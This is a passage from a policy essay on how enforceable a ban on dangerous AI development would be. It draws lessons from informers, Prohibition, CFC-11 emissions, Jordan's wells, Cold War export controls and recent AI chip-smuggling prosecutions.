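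An insider had given the police information five years earlier. In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping families to sue the sect, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, left the sect a few months later and sent the police an anonymous map showing where the child's body lay. The police searched and found nothing. Okazaki also extorted money from the sect in return for his silence. The police found the body in 1995, after the subway attack.

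After the gas attack in Matsumoto, the police focused on an innocent man whose wife was in a coma from the gas. In July 1994 people living near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of foul fumes, and by November the police had found traces of sarin production in the soil. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995. Followers in the armed forces warned Aum's leaders, who ordered the subway attack for 20 March.

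Aum did not need to bribe the police to avoid being stopped. Several regional forces each held part of the evidence, and officers were wary of raiding a registered religion. Japan also had no law against making sarin until a month after the attack. A clear ban would have removed that obstacle, which is a fair argument for banning dangerous AI development. The other failures could happen under any law. Aum also had its own informers, who passed on information faster than the people who had talked to the police.

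### Informers who invent

A state that relies on informers can also act on a lie. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer later codenamed "Curveball", arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He falsely told German intelligence that he had worked on lorries fitted out as mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The Germans passed about a hundred reports of his claims to the Americans. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case for invading Iraq. The Americans did not question al-Janabi themselves until 2004.

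The mobile biological weapons laboratories that the Iraqi defector Rafid al-Janabi described to German intelligence did not exist. He admitted in 2011 that he had made them up because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He had seemed a good informer, with technical training and a plausible job. He also wanted asylum, which gave him a motive to lie, and any scheme to protect informers would create the same motive.

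Al-Janabi's account was easy to check. A few days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the site where he said the lorries had driven in and out, and found a wall blocking the route. The invasion still began the following month.

Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on Iraq, published in July 2004, found the same problem in London. Britain's foreign intelligence service had relied on a few main sources. It had withdrawn one source's reports as unreliable, and Butler thought important reports from another were open to doubt. An allied service's reports on mobile laboratories were seriously flawed. Two other sources still looked reliable, but their reports had been less alarming than the rest. The officials who wrote the assessments had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified.

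Other claims about Iraq came from forged papers. BASIC (2018), a British and American security think tank, describes how the two countries' agencies concealed information from each other. A story about Iraq buying uranium survived until shortly before the war, when the UN's chief nuclear inspector announced that the documents behind it were forgeries. The National Security Archive notes the suspicion that some exiles and defectors supplied information to influence American policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) already expected Iraq to turn out to have had far less than officials had claimed.

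Officials also used the accounts of truthful informers selectively. Kamel told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War, which was largely correct. Western politicians later cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid its weapons programmes, but left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed.

A convincing informer is often wrong because innocent countries far outnumber guilty ones. Suppose 2 countries in 100 are hiding a forbidden project, half of such projects produce a credible informer, and 5 percent of the innocent countries produce a credible liar. Enforcers would get about one true report and five false ones. If they acted only when a second, independent informer confirmed the first, about two reports in three would be true, but they would miss three quarters of the real projects. The second informer must also be independent in fact.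 One of the sources who seemed to support Curveball was a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator.

Inspecting the site is a far better test than finding another informer, provided the enforcer can get in and accepts what the inspectors find. This also favours a chip limit over a research ban, because a chip limit gives inspectors something definite to look for.

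Lies can also encourage violations. Until 1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to convince the Soviet Union that America was continuing a biological weapons programme it had in fact ended. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the Soviet programme that such stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded that they had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. A rival government or a business competitor could still spread similar rumours about a covert AI project, and a country that believed them might start a real one.

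### The programmes nobody found

Every case in the table eventually became public, as all three of Grimes's scandals did, so the table makes exposure look more certain than it is.

The effect can be large. Suppose every secret programme has a 5 percent chance of exposure each year and closes after ten years if still secret. About 40 percent would be exposed, on average less than five years after they began, and the other 60 percent would never be found. Historians who knew only about the exposed programmes would conclude that such secrets always come out.

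A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because intelligence agencies sometimes stop a project early and keep quiet about it to protect the informer. Chang's role in Taiwan stayed obscure for years, and might have remained so if he had been less important. Nobody knows how many other programmes ended this way, so the true rate of detection could be higher or lower than the rate among known cases.

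South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is a rare known case of one that might have stayed secret. The country built six bombs in the 1980s, with at most 300 people working on them at any one time. Foreign governments had strong suspicions because a Soviet satellite had spotted preparations for a test in 1977, but no insider revealed the bombs to the public. The government dismantled them, and President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that they had existed. The insiders' silence was not very surprising, since even at Grimes's highest leak rate, a group of 300 has only about a 50% chance of exposure over ten years.

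IAEA inspectors checked the announcement with the full cooperation of the government that had kept the secret. They had the production records, access to every relevant site and interviews with former managers, but they could still account for the highly enriched uranium only to within about 5 percent, or up to 25 kilograms, the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. They found no evidence that any was missing, but they could not prove that the declaration was complete.

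## Bans on goods that are profitable to make

Governments ran most of the secret weapons programmes and ordered their officials to protect them, whereas private businesses that break a ban face inspectors and police ordered to stop them. These businesses usually break the ban for profit, which also gives them money for bribes. Three such bans are well documented: American Prohibition, the worldwide ban on the refrigerant CFC-11, and Jordan's campaign against illegal wells.

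### The Prohibition service

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution banned making, transporting or selling alcoholic drinks. The federal service responsible for the ban had about 1,500 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,800 in 1930. The best evidence on their honesty comes from a government inquiry, the Wickersham Commission, in its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931).

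By June 1930 the US Prohibition service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, or about one in eleven. The grounds included bribery, extortion, theft and forgery. On average, the service dismissed about 4 percent of its staff for cause each year. The Wickersham Commission warned that these figures covered only offences that had been discovered and proved, and it did not estimate how many others there were.

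Few of the culprits seem to have faced a court. The service had dismissed 875 people by February 1926, but over roughly the same six years the courts convicted only 148 of its staff, some of them for drunkenness. A corrupt agent mainly risked losing the job, and the job was not worth much, so a smaller bribe was enough to corrupt him. Most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year in 1920, and turnover among enforcement staff averaged 40 percent a year, so a typical agent might expect to stay for two or three years.

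Politicians had handed out the posts as favours, and the service gave its agents no special training until 1927. That year Congress put them under civil service rules, and 59 percent of those who took the qualifying examination failed. Dismissals for cause then fell from 197 in 1928 to 85 in 1930, even though the service had grown. Managers may have caught fewer offenders, but the commission also reported that judges and prosecutors had come to trust the agents more. As in Gujarat, better rules for choosing inspectors probably made them more honest.

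Even if the prohibition agents had been honest, they would still have needed honest officials in other parts of government. The Wickersham Commission found corruption among police and prosecutors, sometimes across whole communities, and among the marshals who carried out court orders. Politicians obstructed inquiries into permits for industrial alcohol, which bootleggers diverted and sold as drink. Customs officers and coastguards had little respect for the prohibition agents and did not readily work with them.

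Even successful prosecutions often achieved little. In three crowded city districts, only 4 to 6 percent of federal convictions led to imprisonment, compared with 41 percent in the federal courts as a whole. Prosecutors there had so many cases that they offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas. The commission thought this let the organised trade treat protecting its employees as an ordinary business expense.

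### How much less Americans drank

Nobody kept reliable sales figures for illegal alcohol, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. It estimates that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years.

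Other estimates suggest a smaller effect. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of Prohibition, cites the economist Clark Warburton's finding that Americans may have bought about 20 percent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) concludes that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, by 10 to 20 percent. An earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999), even allowed that the ban might have slightly increased drinking, perhaps because forbidding alcohol made it more attractive.

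The ban probably reduced drinking, but much less by the end than at the beginning. Consumption stayed almost the same for a while after the ban ended. This suggests that the law was no longer preventing much drinking, although the Depression had also left people with less to spend. According to the commission, the ban succeeded early on because violators were cautious until about 1921, not knowing how strong enforcement would be. Once they found out, they expanded. A new ban on AI development might also work best in its first years, before potential violators learn how strongly it is enforced.

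A one-third cut in drinking is worthwhile as a health measure because each drink people give up does some good, but a one-third cut in dangerous AI projects would be a failure for a ban meant to stop them all.

The commission blamed much of the failure on public opinion. Many people had supported Prohibition to close the saloons, and few wanted them back. But the law also banned beer too weak to make anyone drunk, and its supporters had never agreed that everyone should stop drinking. Citizens who normally upheld the law became lukewarm or hostile towards Prohibition, and informers disgusted them. A neighbour who smelled a still therefore had little reason to call the police and might lose friends by doing so.

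A ban on AI development could lose support in the same way. Somebody who wants to prevent superintelligence may not see why a university should need permission to own 17 chips, or why a student should go to prison for publishing a faster training method. Engineers who think the rules are excessive may not report even the dangerous violations they know about.

### A gas that crossed the border

CFC-11 is a chemical once common in refrigerators and foam insulation. It damages the ozone layer, so countries agreed to phase it out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the ban covered developing countries from 2010. Reported production had fallen close to zero by 2006. But in May 2018, according to the trade publication Global Insulation, scientists announced that emissions had risen by about 25 percent since 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings leak some CFC-11, but these leaks could not easily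 explain an increase.

For *Blowing it* (2018), investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, posed as buyers and talked to Chinese foam manufacturers and chemical traders. Of the 25 producers they contacted, 18 companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, and executives described it as common practice. The chemical was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Space Daily's *Chinese foam industry responsible for rise in CFC-11 emissions* adds that the operators knew they were breaking the law. Several told the investigators that inspectors rarely came and that workers could easily hide the evidence during inspections.

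The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal ozone-killer CFCs a major threat requiring swift action* describes independent laboratory tests that found CFC-11 in samples of the foam. The tests matter because a salesman may exaggerate to a customer, and a campaigning group has an interest in a dramatic result.

The other evidence came from air measurements on several continents, reported in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019). Stations outside Asia recorded what scientists would expect from falling regional emissions. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. According to the scientists' own account in Dialogue Earth, they used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled and traced them mainly to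 the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the surrounding area.

Researchers estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more of the banned gas per year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that this accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. The undercover interviews could, but they could not establish how much gas the whole country was releasing.

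Chinese authorities closed some illegal production plants, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their pre-2013 level. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement caused most of the decline, though other factors may have contributed.

A foam maker had only needed to deceive or bribe a local inspector to escape punishment. But the CFC-11 that leaked drifted to stations in South Korea and Japan, where scientists beyond the inspector's influence measured it and published the results. The only ways to hide it from them were to prevent the leaks or stop using CFC-11. Few lawbreakers leave evidence so far outside the control of local officials.

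The method was slow, though, with about five years between the start of the rise and the first public report. It also depended on stations being in the right places. The Conversation (2019) points out that the network has gaps, and about half of the global increase had no identified source. An AI project might finish in less time than it took to notice the rise, and it emits nothing as distinctive as CFC-11.

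The foam industry also gives little reason to rely on insiders to report violations. Workers, executives and traders at 18 companies knew about a crime, and some discussed it freely with a potential customer. None of these accounts mentions an employee who reported it to the authorities.

### Wells in the north and farms in the south

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a political scientist at Georgetown University who posts as Tim uses Jordan's water shortage to consider how governments could stop firms from building dangerous AI. He studies why undemocratic governments close businesses, and says he is not an expert on AI. *Between Regulation and Targeted Expropriation* (Liptrot and Hussein, 2020), the main academic study of the case, draws on satellite images and interviews with 18 officials, academics and aid workers.

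Jordan's cities needed more water, and farmers in the north were draining the aquifers faster than rain refilled them. In 2013 the water ministry began a campaign against illegal wells. The minister ordered his staff to dynamite them and send him photographs.

Each northern district had hundreds of farms scattered across the desert. Some farmers got permits to clean an old well and used them to drill a new one. Others piped water between farms to disguise its source, and one hid a well under his bed. Local inspectors knew about many of these tricks but often kept the information from the capital, and the area under crops kept growing. According to Tim, a visiting academic found that one office had a list of wells and refused to send it.

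The inspectors had reasons well beyond bribery for leaving working wells open. *A Street View of Groundwater Policymaking and Management in Azraq, Jordan* (Al-Amin, Evers and Hermans, 2024) draws on interviews with three of them, along with farmers and experts. The inspectors thought the water shortage was a hoax. They came from farming families and did not want to destroy livelihoods. Well-connected farmers could get fines cancelled, and some met inspectors with violence. So the inspectors negotiated, filling in only the wells that nobody was using and reporting progress to the ministry.

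An informer did come forward once, complaining to the inspectors that somebody was drilling a new well. The inspectors asked the police to go with them. When the inspectors realised they were outnumbered and the police were unlikely to arrive, they asked the drillers to stop and left. In this case premise 2 held but premise 3 failed, although nobody seems to have paid a bribe. Three inspectors cannot represent the whole service, but Liptrot and Hussein also heard that junior officials protected farmers by not reporting new wells.

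In 2018 and 2019 an American-funded project used satellite data to estimate that crops in the Azraq basin were consuming 60 million cubic metres of water a year. The official figure was 35 million. The ministry used the technique to look for new wells, but not to calculate farmers' bills. One local manager said that the Ministry of Agriculture's rules prevented it, and another official predicted a revolution if the billing changed. As with CFC-11, local officials could not hide the physical evidence, but in Jordan the national government did not want to act on all of it.

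The government had more success in Mudawarra, a remote part of the southern desert with just three large commercial farms. It wanted the water there for a pipeline to the capital that cost about $1 billion. It closed all three farms in 2013, and satellite images confirm that they stayed closed. Anyone starting a new farm would have to truck in expensive irrigation equipment, and green fields are easy to spot in an empty desert.

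### Two conditions for a workable ban

Tim draws two conditions from this contrast and thinks either could make a ban on dangerous AI enforceable. The first is peer reporting. People in a trade always know more about it than the authorities do, so if they accept the rule, they will report each other and enforcement will be cheap. If AI engineers think the danger is imaginary, they will cover for their colleagues, as Jordan's farmers did.

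The second is a high start-up cost, which gives violators more to lose and keeps their number small enough for inspectors to watch. Suppose an office can inspect 50 farms a year. It would reach a tenth of 500 small farms, so a farmer with $5,000 of equipment would lose about $500 a year on average, which one good crop might cover. If there were only three big farms, the office could visit each one every month, and an owner who had invested $1 million in an illegal farm would almost certainly lose it.

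The table compares the cases on both conditions and on whether the violation left a physical trace.

| Ban | Producers | Cost of starting | Physical trace | Did the trade accept the ban? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States | Very many, including households | Low | Weak | Mostly not | Drinking fell sharply, then largely recovered |
| CFC-11, eastern China | Many factories | Low for an existing foam maker | Strong, and measured abroad | No | Emissions rose for years, then fell back |
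| Wells, northern Jordan | Hundreds in each district | Low | Visible by satellite | No | Farming continued to expand |
| Farms, Mudawarra | Three | High | Visible by satellite | No | All three closed |

High start-up cost fits the results fairly well, but it is hard to separate from other advantages. Liptrot and Hussein most often heard a political explanation for Mudawarra. The farms employed mainly Egyptian migrants, so closing them put few Jordanians out of work. The foreign lenders who helped finance the pipeline also had influence over the government. A ban on AI development would lack that political advantage in a country where AI companies employed many voters or supported the stock market.

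Expensive businesses also tend to have powerful owners, who may be hard to punish even when they are few and easy to find. The leases in Mudawarra expired in 2002, but the government renewed them. In 2009 it promised to withdraw them, but a year later it renewed them again. Farther west on the same aquifer, the influential Masri family had to reduce its water use but kept its farms. Officials told Liptrot and Hussein that the family was too powerful to shut down. Its wells were also farther from those supplying the pipeline, which may be another reason it kept its farms.

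The government had its own reason to enforce the ban in Mudawarra, since it wanted the water. Closing the farms freed roughly 35 million cubic metres a year, but the pipeline took 125 million, and the aquifer began to fall ten times faster. A state might be just as willing to close private AI laboratories if it wanted their chips and engineers for its own project.

The trade did not accept the ban in any of these cases, and its members seldom reported each other. That is consistent with Tim's theory, but it doesn't show that acceptance would have been enough to make them report. His positive examples are weak. One is the disarming of post-Soviet states, which he credits to wide acceptance of the ban on chemical weapons, and the other is the plot of a James Bond film. The case of the inspectors in Azraq also suggests that his condition is too narrow, because enforcers have to believe in the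 rule as well, or reports will go no further than the local office.

CFC-11 is the main exception to the theory, because the decline happened without either condition. Insiders stayed silent, but outsiders measured the physical trace it left, and the national government was willing to act. The wells in northern Jordan also left a trace, but the government there was unwilling to use it fully against established farmers.

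Four cases are too few to rank these features with confidence. The effects of the number of producers and the cost of starting are especially hard to separate, since trades that are expensive to enter usually have few producers. Still, the easiest ban to enforce would cover a few large, visible producers and seem fair to people in the trade. A limit on large clusters of chips fits this description much better than a ban on research does.

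That advantage may not last. If training methods keep improving as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, enforcers who began by policing a handful of big companies could face hundreds of small groups within a few years, much like the inspectors in northern Jordan.

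## Export controls on technology, from the Cold War to AI chips

Export controls are hard to enforce because many violations happen after the goods have left the country, where foreign police decide whether to investigate. Western governments have used them to control technology since the late 1940s, starting with goods such as machine tools and electronics. Since 2022, the United States has applied similar rules to the chips that a ban on AI development would also restrict.

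### The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, an informal committee in Paris, to agree on a list of what they would not sell to communist countries. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each member enforced the list under its own laws.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge computer-controlled milling machines. CoCom's list forbade the sale because such machines could shape quieter propellers for submarines. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a much simpler model. Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls, also under false papers. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983.

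The informer was Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for a Japanese trading firm involved in the deal and had since fallen out with the firm. He wrote to CoCom in December 1985, about three years after the first delivery. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and reported finding no violation. Japan reopened the case only after further American pressure and a police inquiry in Norway. The story became public in March 1987, and Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives that May.

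In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave both men suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000. The time limit for prosecuting the main sale had expired, so prosecutors had to rely on later shipments. That August the US Congress imposed a much harsher penalty, barring Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

Nobody seems to have bribed a licensing official. The ministry approved the sale because the form described a machine that was legal to export, and an honest official would probably have done the same. The ministry later made the mistake of asking the suspect whether the informer, Kumagai, was right, and believing the answer. Norwegian police also concluded that firms in several other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines, so Kumagai had exposed only one of several violations.

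### A program that anyone could copy

American officials found in the 1990s that software, unlike a milling machine, does not have to travel by ship. At the time, US law treated strong encryption (software that scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it) as a munition that nobody could export without a licence.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued the case for about three years, then dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

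The rules did restrain companies that wanted to stay within the law. Netscape, which then made the most popular web browser, gave foreign users a version with much weaker encryption. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one of its encrypted messages in eight days. By the time the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000, foreign firms were selling hundreds of encryption products.

A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, removing the control on weights. A ban on publishing better training methods would face much the same problem as the encryption rules, because even though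 it might well silence companies, one person could undo it by publishing the methods anyway.

### What the chip rules forbid

The US Department of Commerce first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it allowed H20 sales again in July. *Diffusion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that China then restricted H20 imports itself.

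The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, says exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, as they already did for China, although some American-owned and preapproved buyers are exempt. It says factories that make advanced chips also need a licence before handing them over, unless the US government accepts the company that designed them.

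The third change covers computing power rented over the internet. Before November, a Chinese company could generally rent banned chips in another country without breaking the law. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models this way. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

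That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. MIRI would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s.

### Fewer than 200 agents

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules. It has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), the partisan site RedState's summary of reporting by The Atlantic. Congress gave the whole bureau about $191 million for fiscal 2024, and enforcement is only part of its work.

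BIS has asked for 290 more export enforcement agents, which would more than double the force. Commerce assigned some of the existing agents to guard its secretary, Howard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time, according to two former officials. The department acknowledges the assignments but says they were temporary and a response to credible threats against him. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a smuggling case.

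The bureau completed 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after the goods had arrived. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the checks. If there were a dozen officers abroad, each did about 135 checks a year, or more than one every two working days. They had to check many kinds of goods besides AI chips.

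Penalties have risen much faster than the number of investigators. BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Cadence Design Systems alone accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total, for selling chip-design tools to forbidden buyers in China. Fines like this deter a company with a known address and a lot to lose, but are less of a threat to a shell company that will have closed by the time anyone visits it.

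### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

The researchers combined two separate estimates. For one, they added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100s. They reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

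The other estimate multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, with an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. It relied heavily on journalists who had contacted dealers, and its median was about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but their ranges are so wide (180,000 to 1.6 million, and 230,000 to 2.3 million) that some overlap was almost certain.

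Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations in the Super Micro case, and prosecutors have charged nobody in the Megaspeed case.

The other weak point is the share of smuggling that is detected, which is the most useful figure for judging the enforcers. Epoch AI assumes a share of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had correctly identified 150,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1.5 million at the low detection rate and under 190,000 at the high one.

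Other estimates provide less independent support than their number suggests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended this work to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can advertise chips that do not exist.

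Customs records offer a better check because they do not depend on what smugglers tell journalists. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also reflect differences in how countries record goods in transit. The comparison covers only one route, so it provides little evidence about the upper end of the estimates.

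Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It says this almost certainly understates the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents.

### The prosecutions

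American authorities say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table compares the main recent cases with the Toshiba affair. No prosecutor in these cases is known to have accused an official of taking a bribe.

| Case | People accused | When it ran | How it came to light | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba–Kongsberg | Two executives convicted | 1981–84 | An insider wrote to CoCom | Convictions in 1988 |
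| Super Micro servers | Three charged | 2023–25, allegedly | Not public | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant yet to appear |
| Earthmade Computer | One charged, plus unnamed co-conspirators | 2023–24, allegedly | Not public | Owner arrested, no verdict reported |
| Taiwan, B300 chips | Nine charged | Not reported | Not reported | Indicted in September 2026, no verdict reported |
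| Megaspeed | Nobody charged | Under investigation since 2024 | Commerce's monitoring systems | Criminal investigation |

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office and a broker, Willy Sun, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

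Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

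Supermicro's internal controls partly worked, according to the indictment. Its compliance staff noticed the customer's growing orders, blocked shipments and began audits. But Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations that Liaw and Chang got the blocks lifted and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Fortune (2026) dates the start of one audit to late 2024, about half a year before the $510 million of shipments. Supermicro (2026) described itself as a victim of the scheme in a letter to its shareholders and customers, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

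If the charges are true, the accused men did not need to corrupt the whole compliance team, because two managers could override it. This is the single-protector problem from the bribery models, occurring inside a private company.

Prosecutors also say that the group filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to convince auditors that the real ones had never left. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies, while security cameras filmed them. As far as anyone knows, the enforcers were honest, and the group tried to deceive them instead. Because the dummies could not run, an inspector who asked to see some of the servers running would have had a good chance of discovering the fraud.

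Far more people than the three defendants must have known something. Prosecutors mention several brokers, the customer's executives and a logistics company that repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the common eight chips per server, people had to unpack, relabel or move roughly 10,000 servers.

The Justice Department mentions no informer in its announcement, though it would probably keep quiet to protect one. If nobody came forward, that would not be surprising under Grimes's model. Even at his highest leak rate, a hundred insiders who knew the secret for two and a half years would have only about a 6 percent chance of exposing it.

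News of other arrests apparently frightened the group but did not stop it. According to the indictment, an executive sent Liaw an article about accused chip smugglers and wrote that he was "very concerned". When a broker sent Liaw news of more arrests in August 2025, he allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and carried on. Zhou found that a raid on one cartel made confessions more likely in related ones, but the companies in those cartels could expect leniency for confessing. A smuggler who reads about someone else's arrest may simply become more careful. Rewards for reporting, which Congress has considered for chip smuggling, might have more effect on the people who packed the boxes.

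The second American case became public on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send restricted servers to China through other countries. Officials also say the Chinese government was among the buyers, but both claims are still allegations.

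The indictment cites bank records and emails. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). One order of 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). It isn't clear why he told the official or what the official did about it. The arrest came about two years after the alleged scheme ended, and by then the buyers had probably made plenty of use of the servers.

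Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports to China of B300 chips, one of Nvidia's newer models. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions the case but not how investigators discovered it.

At least one AI chip case besides Sun's has led to a conviction. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global and 1,776 H100s. BIS counts 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, but that figure covers every kind of controlled export.

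### A suspect that could keep buying

Officials were suspicious of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for at least 22 months before they restricted its purchases. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged a possible diversion of chips. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

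The suspicion rests partly on press reports, cited by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

The US Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, until 23 November 2026. According to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell decision. Nvidia says it had the department's permission.

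CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports a possible explanation from four former Commerce officials, who said the department had stopped adding companies to the list altogether. One said that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, but that their directors did nothing. The officials spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, and Commerce did not respond to the allegations. But the public record supports part of their account, since more than a year passed with no additions to the list.

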